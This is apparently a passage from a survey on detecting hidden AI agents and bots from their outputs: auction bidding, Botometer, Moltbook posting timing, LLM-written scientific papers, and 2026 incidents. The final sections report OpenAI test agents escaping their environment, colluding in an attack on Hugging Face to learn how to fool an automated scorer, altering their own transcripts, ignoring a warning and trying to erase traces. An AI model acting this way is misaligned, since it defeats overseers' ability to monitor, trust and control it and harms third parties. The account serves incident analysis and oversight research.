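Grouping identities by operator raised the index by 247.5%, and adding groups based on similar bidding brought the rise to 324.5%. The first increase is much more reliable. Without labels, the estimated rise ranged from 63% to 189% depending only on how the grouping procedure broke ties. At one threshold, the procedure split a single operator's five identities and merged two separately labelled operators who together held 17.5% of the highest bids.

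The method counts operators better than it detects conspiracies, because one company bidding under two identities can look just like a cartel. Five pairs of identities each belonged to a single company. Bids within these pairs had correlations of up to 0.992, and the two members of each pair hardly ever outbid each other for the top position.

The count also would not reveal how many of those decision-makers were AI agents. Two rival firms using the same model would probably still count as two, because a correlation of 0.053 is far too small to merge them. An authority would need to know which model each firm used to treat them as one source of decisions.

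## Social networks: telling bots from people by their activity

Researchers can see what a social network account posts, whom it follows and when it is active, whereas a bidder in a block auction reveals little more than a price and a time. Since 2014, researchers have used these records to look for automated accounts, but they mistook many people for bots. In 2026, researchers tried to work out which accounts on Moltbook, a network meant only for AI agents, had people behind them.

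### How Botometer scored accounts

In May 2014, researchers at Indiana University released BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, a free service that estimated how closely a Twitter account resembled known bots. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) reported in *BotOrNot* that the service had served more than a million requests.

The tool calculated over 1,000 features of each account. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* groups them into six families: personal data, friends, social network, timing of activity, language and emotion. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learned from accounts labelled "bot" or "human" which features tended to go with each label. It then scored new accounts from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bot-like accounts.

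Botometer's developers warned users against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot. But social scientists who wanted to count bots needed a cut-off. In 2018, the Pew Research Center chose 0.43 and attributed two-thirds of tweeted links to popular websites to automated accounts. Keller and Klinger (2019) chose 0.76 and reported that bots made up 9.9% of German political parties' followers during the 2017 election campaign.

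### Politicians who scored as bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts, collecting every account's score daily for three months in 2019. Nearly half of the accounts were obvious cases: 516 German and 502 American national politicians, 928 openly labelled bots that mostly tweeted in English, and 27 German-language bots. Botometer's developers had labelled the other 2,161.

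Across all the accounts, the tool gave a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person 85% of the time. But people greatly outnumber bots on Twitter, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser reweighted the data to make 15% of accounts bots, the developers' own estimate for Twitter. At Keller and Klinger's cut-off, only 59% of flagged accounts were then bots, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. When the only people in the data were German politicians, 24% of flags were correct and the tool missed about 90% of the bots. With so few bots among the accounts, a false-positive rate of just 5.6% is enough to make most of those flags wrong.

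The tool seemed to work much better on Americans. With the same English-language bots in both comparisons, a bot outscored an American politician 93% of the time and a German one 77% of the time. Language is the obvious explanation, but the tool's training data may also have contributed. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) found that 47% of members of Congress on Twitter scored as bots in April 2018, at a cut-off of 0.5, and only 0.4% in May 2019. Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that the developers had meanwhile added these accounts to the training data as examples of people. If so, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's American results, also from spring 2019, partly reflect the tool's performance on accounts it was trained on.

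Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the openly labelled bots scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. Scores collected on a single day could therefore give a different bot count from scores collected a week later.

### Checking the flagged accounts by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil also argued that counting bots this way is circular. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible labels an account with features *x* a bot when

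*p*(bot) × *p*(*x* | bot) > (1 − *p*(bot)) × *p*(*x* | human).

Here *p*(bot) is the share of accounts that are bots, which the study is meant to measure. Choosing a cut-off amounts to assuming a value for this share. The assumption matters little if bots and people rarely have similar features, but Botometer's scores for the two groups overlapped heavily.

They demonstrated this on 521,991 followers of German parties in May 2019. At a cut-off of 0.5, 67% of the followers counted as bots, and at 0.76, 52% did. Keller and Klinger had also used a cut-off of 0.76 less than two years earlier and found 9.9%.

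Gallwitz and Kreil then examined 109 of the accounts that scored above 0.76, spread evenly through the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, and a new account with a single tweet reliably scored near the maximum. Others had been inactive for months or had shared a result from a mobile game.

The followers included many dormant accounts, so a study of active users was a fairer test. Dunn and colleagues had shared a list of 197,971 accounts they flagged among those that tweeted about vaccines. Of the 121 that Gallwitz and Kreil could examine, 116 showed no sign of automation. The other five used some automation, for example to post job openings, but none used it to spread criticism of vaccines. At least two accounts were on the list because they had retweeted an appeal to find a blood donor for a dog, and the appeal mentioned vaccinations.

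Many of the vaccine accounts belonged to doctors and researchers who used their real names, so these false positives are hard to dispute. The broader conclusion, that the best estimate of social bots among the party followers is zero, is less secure, because finding none in 109 is compatible with a share of up to 2.7% at 95% confidence. Gallwitz and Kreil also had to judge the accounts by their public activity, so a bot that imitated a person well enough could have fooled them too.

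### The developers' reply and the end of live scoring

The developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might have been partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found one such case, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others were inactive.

A fourth version of Botometer followed in 2020. In the developers' tests, a bot outscored a person 99% of the time. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agreed that it was better but thought it still had too little training data in languages other than English. *Botometer 101* (2022), the developers' tutorial, warned that scores from different versions are usually not comparable. *Social Bots* (2023), a later guide to bot detection, acknowledged that the tool still had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of account. It recommended that researchers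 label a batch of accounts from their own setting and train a classifier on those. This is close to what the critics had asked for, and it requires researchers to establish some ground truth first.

Botometer no longer tracks current Twitter activity. The version released in June 2024 supplies stored scores based on data from before June 2023, according to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*, a notice from the tool's developers. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* notes that users can still calculate new scores if they provide the data themselves.

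### Posting intervals on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Many used OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a language model on a schedule, called a heartbeat, and gives it files describing its personality and tasks. Within days, agents appeared to be debating their consciousness, declaring humanity obsolete and founding a religion called Crustafarianism.

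Then the security company Wiz found that the site had left its database open. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but they belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and the news site 404 Media reported that anyone could post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to separate the agents from the people. An agent that wakes on a scheduled heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post at irregular times.

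Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CV) that Abrantes-Metz and colleagues applied to perch prices, here the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their average. These two invented accounts each post six times in 20 hours:

| | Posting times | Intervals in minutes | Average | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 00:00, 04:05, 07:55, 12:00, 16:10, 20:00 | 245, 230, 245, 250, 230 | 240 | 8.4 | 0.03 |
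| Account B | 00:00, 00:10, 00:30, 12:00, 12:20, 20:00 | 10, 20, 690, 20, 460 | 240 | 283 | 1.18 |

Under Li's cut-offs, A is autonomous and B is under human influence. For comparison, posts that arrive completely at random have a CV of about 1.

| CV | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

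The shares cover only accounts with at least five posts, which were 18% of the 55,932 in the data.

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines to the first account to post about each, and found that none of these accounts was clearly autonomous. But Li could classify only four of them by timing. If 15% of accounts are autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous account about half the time. Li's other evidence is that the themes became rarer after the site had been offline for a while, but fads tend to become rarer over time anyway.

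### The shutdown as a check

That interruption was Li's main test of the method. According to Li, the security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and when the site returned on 3 February, every agent's login had been reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-operated accounts had returned first, as expected if the CV detects human involvement.

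The conclusion is weaker than it looks because Li interprets the restart in two incompatible ways. Elsewhere in the study, the autonomous share rises to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and Li explains that heartbeat agents came back before the people did because they needed no reconfiguration. If either order of return counts as confirmation, the restart is not much of a test.

The outage could also have created the irregularity. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, apart from one gap of 68 hours, the length of the outage according to Li's start and end times. (Li calls it 44 hours.) If its record has *n* intervals, then

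CV = 16√(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 16).

With 30 intervals, this is 1.87. It stays above 1.0 for any record of between 4 and about 220 intervals, and an agent on that schedule could have made at most about 70 posts in Li's two weeks. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing this gap. A perfectly regular agent that posted before the outage and returned promptly would therefore count as human-influenced, which might explain much of the 87.7%.

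The site may not have been offline for that long. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) uses an archive with no comments between the morning of 31 January and early on 2 February, but 38,166 posts. All but the first seven hours of that period fall within Li's outage, and even at the peak rate Li reports, those seven hours would account for only about 12,500 of the posts. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) also quotes Moltbook posts dated 1 and 2 February. If agents posted throughout, the gap distorted fewer records, but there was no clean interruption to use as a test.

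The study's other evidence for the timing measure is mixed. Neither promotional language nor the owner's Twitter profile was significantly associated with it, although Li had reported in the abstract of an earlier version that the content and ownership signals agreed with the timing. Li also grouped posts by meaning and found that posts from irregular accounts were concentrated in the promotion and spam groups. Writing in human-influenced groups averaged 2.8 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 in groups that leaned autonomous. Li calls this independent validation, but it is weak support because software can send spam without a person prompting each post.

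### Regular people and irregular agents

A person who schedules posts in advance would look autonomous by this test. So would an agent whose owner had told it to advertise a cryptocurrency every four hours, even though the owner had made every decision that mattered. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that Moltbook agents get their beliefs, topics and posting rules from files that people write, and describes the agents as closer to programmable personas than independent actors. The CV can suggest that a schedule triggered the posts, but it doesn't show who decided their content.

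The opposite error is at least as likely, because an agent that wakes on schedule does not have to post each time. If it posts at random on a fraction *p* of the times it wakes, the CV of its intervals is √(1 − *p*), so it must post more than 75% of those times to stay below 0.5. An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71, which is in Li's unclear range even though no human is involved.

The length of the heartbeat is also uncertain. Li assumed that agents checked Moltbook at most once every four hours, or six times a day, but the accounts Li classified as autonomous made a median of 11.3 posts a day. Eziz found almost no four-hour rhythm across the site, although different start times could have hidden one. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenClaw's default heartbeat as 30 minutes. Agents on that schedule would rarely post at every heartbeat,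 so the intervals between their posts would be less regular than Li expected.

Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the CV for the 100 most active agents that were still posting at the end of their 40-day study. Using a cut-off of 0.7, they classed 99 as irregular. The busiest had made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, so it was certainly software. This shows how badly a cut-off can fail when applied to a different record of the same agents, though it isn't a direct test of Li's method, which left out comments because agents often write them in response to others.

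Lewis concludes that regular timing can settle the question but irregular timing cannot. An agent may wake early because someone mentioned it, or miss a turn because its owner closed a laptop. One agent, eudaemon_0, posted two comments of more than 700 characters less than a millisecond apart. Patterns like this rule out a person typing. Lewis thinks they also rule out a person directing the agent, but someone could have told it what to argue and let it send the comments in a batch.

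The first of Li's headline themes, consciousness, may be an example. Li traces it to a post about "error correction" in several fields and judges that a person carefully composed the post. The post appears to be by Dominus, an agent in Lewis's study. That same night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Software was clearly running the account, but Li may still be right that a person suggested the topic.

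Researchers could measure these errors using records from agents whose operation is known, which Li acknowledges not having. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that researchers ran themselves on Moltbook, scheduled to wake every 20 minutes. Each agent completed about 400 of a possible 504 sessions in a week. The researchers restarted failed sessions by hand, sometimes at a different pace, which altered the timing of agents that otherwise followed a fixed routine.

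Timing tests give very different answers. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) looked at the hours when agents posted, since a program doesn't need to sleep, and flagged 942 of 10,659 agents (8.8%) as possibly human-controlled. Li's figure was 54.8%. The samples differ, but a gap this large suggests that the tests measure different things.

Timing was more useful for linking accounts to each other. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li took this to mean that one person ran all four, although their comments were more varied than usual, which could point to several operators. Either way, the accounts were probably working together, and that conclusion holds whether a language model or a simple script wrote the comments.

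### Language-model accounts elsewhere

As a group, Moltbook's agents did not behave like people. Eziz found that only about 10% of Moltbook comments got a direct reply, compared with 36% in a Reddit sample, and that half of the replies on Moltbook came within five seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 3.3% of interactions went both ways, compared with 22–60% on human networks.

These differences may be due more to Moltbook than to language models. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents changed their behaviour almost immediately when the site changed its rate limits or the checklist they followed. An owner who wanted an agent to pass as a person could presumably tell it to wait before replying and to return to old conversations. On Chirper.ai, another network of language-model agents, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that agents influenced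 each other and associated with similar agents, much as people do.

A difference between groups also doesn't reliably show whether a single post is automated. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) concludes that no method can tell whether an individual Moltbook post was autonomous or directed by a person, although patterns across many agents are still informative. Direct challenges such as CAPTCHAs are no longer reliable either, because Lewis reports that agents passed every type in recent tests.

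Researchers who study ordinary sites have mostly stopped relying on behaviour alone. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), a method for finding language-model accounts on Twitter, combines activity records with programs that estimate whether AI wrote each tweet. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026) applies Li's idea to online markets, but treats regular timing only as a sign of "automation-consistent behavior". Li expects sites without a heartbeat to need other methods. Those sites would include the public wikis where OpenAI's agents turned up in 2026.

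## Scientific abstracts: estimating the share written with AI

Researchers used bot scores to decide whether each account was a bot, and many of those decisions were wrong. Researchers who study scientific writing usually estimate what share of a large collection of texts had help from a language model. This is easier, and they can do it without identifying any of those texts. Inference from outcomes alone has probably worked better here than anywhere else.

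### Counting excess words

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and some unusual words soon became much more common in scientific papers. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) measured this change in 15.1 million English abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 and listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They borrowed their approach from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

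For each word, they took the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022, *p*₂₀₂₁ and *p*₂₀₂₂, and projected the share for 2024:

*q* = *p*₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(*p*₂₀₂₂ − *p*₂₀₂₁, 0)

The projection continues any earlier rise in a word's use but ignores any earlier fall, so it tends to understate the excess. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected. The share of abstracts containing the more ordinary word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points above its projection. If language models caused that whole excess, they helped with at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share should be higher, because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain "potential" and others would have contained it without AI.

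Kobak and colleagues raised this lower bound by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. The excess was 13.6% for a list of 291 rare words and 13.4% for a separate list of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "notably". They averaged the two to get 13.5%, or at least 200,000 papers a year.

Vocabulary changes every year, so the researchers ran the same analysis on earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its projection by more than one percentage point. The pandemic produced up to 190 excess words in a year, nearly all of them related to its subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454 excess words, nearly all of them related to style. A new research topic is unlikely to make authors across biomedicine start writing "delves", so a new writing tool is by far the most likely cause.

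The lower bound was about 20% in computational fields and for papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan, but about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia. For computational papers from China, it reached 41%. Native speakers may use language models just as often but delete more of the words that sound unnatural, which could explain some of this spread.

### Separating a mixture

To estimate the share itself, an investigator also needs to know how often AI-written texts contain a word. If *a* is the share of texts written with AI, then

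observed frequency = (1 − *a*) × human frequency + *a* × AI frequency.

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human texts and 11% of AI texts, and now appears in 3% of all texts. If *a* is the share of texts written with AI, then 3 = (1 − *a*) × 1 + *a* × 11, so *a* is 2/10, or 20%. The excess over the human rate, 3% − 1%, would alone give a lower bound of only 2%.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied this to the reviews that experts write of papers submitted to AI conferences. They took the human frequencies from reviews written before ChatGPT, and the AI frequencies from reviews that they had a language model write. For each sentence *x*ᵢ, they used its adjectives to calculate its probability under the human distribution, *P*(*x*ᵢ), and under the AI distribution, *Q*(*x*ᵢ). They then chose the value of *a* that makes the whole collection most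 probable, which is the one that maximises

Σ log[(1 − *a*)*P*(*x*ᵢ) + *a* *Q*(*x*ᵢ)].

In tests on mixtures containing 0% to 25% AI text, the method's estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for two conferences and within 2.4 for a third. The best detector that classified texts one by one was off by as much as 6.2 points on familiar material and 11.2 on unfamiliar material. For real reviews written after ChatGPT's release, the method estimated that AI wrote 10.6% of sentences at one conference and 16.9% at another.

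*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 1.12 million papers, with errors below 3.5 percentage points on mixtures with a known AI share. By September 2024, the method attributed 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts to AI, and 7.7% in mathematics abstracts. For November 2022, when the true share should have been close to zero, the estimates were between 2.4% and 3.4% in the four fields reported.

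These tests check the arithmetic better than the assumptions, because the AI text in the mixtures came from the researchers' own prompts. In 2024, Liang and colleagues found that changing the prompt made little difference, but other evidence is less reassuring. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, note that two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 18% and 35%.

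### Conditions that are wearing off

Researchers studying scientific abstracts had better conditions than most investigators of hidden AI. They knew when the change began, whereas Assad and colleagues had to infer each petrol station's start date from its prices. They had years of earlier text that ChatGPT could not have influenced, and enough documents to measure the frequency of even rare words precisely. They could also generate AI text themselves, which let them test their methods on text whose origin they knew.

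The start date is still known, but the projection gets further from the last clean data every year. Nobody can observe how people would write in 2026 if chatbots had never existed. Some people pick up phrases from the AI-written text they read, and an excess-word count can't distinguish this from direct use of a chatbot. Others avoid those phrases so they don't look like chatbot users.

Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, show how much the estimate depends on the assumed trend in word use without AI. They counted 38 marker words in 207,111 astronomy papers. If the words' pre-2020 upward trend would have continued without AI, 54% of papers in 2025 had AI help, with a statistical error of ±8 percentage points. If the trend would have stopped in 2020, the figure is 80%. Counting more papers would reduce the statistical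 error but would not settle which assumption is right.

The baseline can also be wrong for particular groups, because a word that is rare in one country's engineering papers may be common in another's. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) addresses this by estimating each group's share twice, once with a human baseline shared by all groups and once with a baseline from the group's own country and field.

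Samples of AI text go out of date as models change. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 2.1 million preprints, estimated AI word frequencies from abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, and newer models may not favour the same words. Saad and Ting used 392 papers whose authors had disclosed their use of a language model. This keeps the sample current, but authors who disclose may write differently from those who don't. If they use the marker words twice as often as non-disclosers, the 2025 estimate should be 22 percentage points higher.

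Writers also edit out the telltale words. "Delve" has declined in astronomy papers since mid-2024, after it became known as a sign of AI, although "underscore" was still rising in 2026. Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted papers used the marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026. If 87% of papers had AI help and used the words 1.5 times as often, the overall frequency would be about 1.44 times normal. An analyst who still assumed a factor of 3.5 would estimate the AI-assisted share as 0.44/2.5, or about 17%, instead of 87%.

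The fading depends partly on the projection. In 2026, the marker words were still about 2.5 times as common as before 2020, well above 1.44. Saad and Ting's model apparently attributes the difference to a trend in human writing that nobody can now observe.

### Estimates up to 2026

Holzwarth and colleagues found a way to estimate the share without generating any AI text. Since no word can appear in more than 100% of AI-assisted texts, the mixture formula implies

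*a* ≥ (observed − human) / (1 − human).

In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", compared with a projected 33%. Dividing the 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts projected not to contain the word gives a lower bound of 25% on the share written with AI. With a long enough list of words, nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one of them, and the lower bound comes close to the true share. In simulations with a known share, the result was always within two percentage points of it.

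An analysis of 1.19 million biomedical papers found signs of AI help in 77% of those from 2025 and 89% of those from December 2025. 王 (2026) reports in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* ("90% of biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance") that Kobak at first suspected a mistake in the calculation.

Marker words may become more common for reasons other than AI use. When Saad and Ting used them to estimate the share of astronomy papers written with AI, they got 47% for 2025. The same method gave 51% with ten neutral words, such as "galaxy" and "measured", which there is no reason to expect language models to favour. This happened because the typical astronomy paper grew by about 40% between 2015 and 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once.

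Biomedical papers may not have grown as much. Holzwarth and colleagues also analysed random 255-word passages, which avoids the problem. In December 2025, 68% of passages from discussion sections and 67% from abstracts showed signs of AI help. Any paper with an AI-assisted discussion counts as AI-assisted, so the share of papers was probably at least 68%, even if 89% is too high.

Estimates for other fields vary widely. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) found much lower shares with a more conservative method, which flagged less than 1% of abstracts from before 2023.

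| Study | Texts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts (lower bound) | 13.5% | |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 31% | 53% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 52% | 77% |
| Saad and Ting | Full astronomy papers | 20% | 54% |
| *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* | Civil and environmental engineering abstracts | 11.9% | 18.8% |

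For the first half of 2026, Saad and Ting's estimate for astronomy rises to 87%.

Nobody knows the true share in any of these fields. Disclosures are little help, since only 0.81% of astronomy papers in 2025 mentioned using a language model to write. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledge some use of one, according to Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*. Surveys are closer to the estimates. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing. But the share of researchers who use a chatbot can differ from the share of papers written with one, because a paper with six authors needs only one of them to use it.

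### Judging one text at a time

An accurate estimate for a collection can be nearly useless for judging a single text. In the earlier example, 200 of every 1,000 texts were written with AI. The telltale word appears in 22 of those 200 (11%) and in 8 of the 800 human texts (1%). An investigator who knows both rates can work out the 20% share from the total of 30. But accusing everyone who used the word would falsely accuse eight authors and miss 178 of the 200 who used AI.

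Detectors that classify individual texts combine many more clues, but they can be unfair to some groups of writers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of these essays to AI, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

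Many of these detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When ChatGPT edited the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, the share flagged fell to 12%, so using AI made the essays look more human to the detectors. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the 61% figure is weak evidence of how often current detectors are wrong.

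Estimates for whole collections partly avoid this bias because non-native speakers also wrote many of the texts in the human baseline. This protection weakens if the share of authors who are non-native speakers changes, or if their English improves for reasons other than AI.

### AI assistance and autonomous agents

Even a perfect estimate of AI-assisted text would not show who decided what to write. Nearly all the astronomers who disclosed AI use said they used it for grammar, clarity or language editing. Saad and Ting used it this way too, drafting their paper themselves and then having Claude Opus 5 edit the prose throughout. An autonomous agent that planned the study and wrote the paper could have produced the same words.

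The mixture method can separate some kinds of AI use but not others. In 2024, Liang and colleagues found that the estimate barely changed when ChatGPT corrected typos and grammar in human-written reviews. But when a language model expanded a person's outline into a full review, the method counted the result as AI text, as it would if the model had come up with every point. 王 quotes Andrew Gray of University College London, who sees this as a problem for journals because polished papers and wholly generated ones show similar signs.

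Counting an excess can also help measure harm. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) compared the number of references that match no known publication with the number expected from earlier trends. It estimated that four collections of papers would contain 146,932 invented citations in 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued. The timing suggests that language models, which are known to invent references, caused the excess. But an invented citation looks the same whether an author copied it from a chatbot or an agent compiled the bibliography alone.

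Usage records show much more about people's part in the work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. When developing a specific research question, the scientists typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. When looking for a new direction, they often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. They followed up on the output of about a third of their requests, for example by asking for checks or revisions.

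## OpenAI's agents in 2026: what identified them

Researchers who infer AI use from petrol prices or scientific abstracts rarely learn whether they were right. In three incidents in 2026, the company that ran the AI agents eventually confirmed their involvement, so we can check which evidence had pointed to an agent. In May and June, OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned German wiki to trade answers to test questions. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. That same month, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

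### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) nevertheless attributed the break-in to an "autonomous agent framework", citing a log of more than 17,000 events. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a forensic report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The report's summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, gives about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days.

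Four features of the record suggested an agent, but each has another possible explanation.

| Feature of the record | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| An action every 22 seconds on average, from many short-lived sandboxes (temporary, isolated computers) | A script, or several people with good tools |
| Most attempts failed, and different ones replaced them | A skilled person working unusually fast |
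| The attack's control channel moved itself between public web services | A script written to do this |
| The software resembled a framework for running AI agents in security research | A person using parts of such a framework |

The failures are probably the best evidence of autonomy. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed, but together they gradually opened a path. A fixed script can't try anything new once its list runs out, and a person would struggle to keep trying new things at this pace. The methods were weak evidence of an agent because a human attacker could have used them too. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* called the techniques mundane and only the autonomy new.

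Nearly all of this evidence came from process records. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face had retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents were using. The outcome was much less informative. It consisted of stolen credentials, some exposed internal data, and five customer datasets the intruder had opened. The names of those datasets suggested a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. That hints at a motive, but a human who wanted to cheat on those tests would have opened the same datasets.

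### How the operator became known

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had caused the intrusion while the company was testing them on ExploitGym. Hugging Face had therefore been right that the agents acted autonomously, and nearly right about the software, since the agents were doing a security exercise.

The source was GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, both with safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately reduced for the test. Hugging Face had wrongly suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without safeguards. There was also no attacker in the usual sense, because nobody at OpenAI had intended the models to leave the test environment.

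Schneier, a security expert, thought there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For five days, nothing Hugging Face had published ruled out that the model came from one.

OpenAI held the internal records throughout, but it didn't make the connection either. According to its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security team to unusual activity in the company's own research systems. On 20 July, the team found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging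 Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

A matching credential is much stronger evidence than similar behaviour, because a long random string almost never appears in two places by chance. But the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where a second intruder could have found them too. In its report, OpenAI therefore treats the match only as a sign that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account, which strengthened the case.

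Hugging Face's evidence contained a clue to OpenAI's involvement before anyone confirmed it. The server name alone would have been ambiguous, because an intruder's records can contain the names of other victims as well as those of the intruder's own equipment.

### What only OpenAI's records showed

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for each other. They published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

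The three investigators found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's forensic report had referred to "the agent". One of the investigators admits to a similar mistake in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. From public information, the investigator had assumed that either a few agents had escaped separately or one agent had created several helpers.

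The number of agents is hard to infer from outside because one agent can use many sandboxes and many agents can share a sandbox. The same problem affects block auctions, where one company may bid under several names.

The agents' purpose was even harder to infer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, were already confident that no legitimate solution existed, and hoped to find out how to make a false one pass. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gave the same explanation on 21 July. That was a reasonable inference from what the agents had opened, because an agent looking for answers would have searched the same datasets as one looking for clues about the scorer. Only the agents' messages and reasoning could distinguish the two motives.

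Based on those records, Wijk and colleagues also report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but took part because they thought it would help other agents' research into cheating.

Even these records were imperfect, because some agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They could not see some of the relevant activity, and they had so much text to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, although they say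 they noted anything important that it removed.

An investigator who has only one company's private records can miss publicly available evidence. In *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, Forman, Kharlov and colleagues (2026) later reconstructed many previously unknown actions from traces on public websites. They found, for example, that the agents had ignored a warning from Hugging Face and tried to remove traces of their work. But by September the researchers knew whose agents to look for, what the agents had been trying to do and on which days they had been active.

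### The jump in edits on a German wiki

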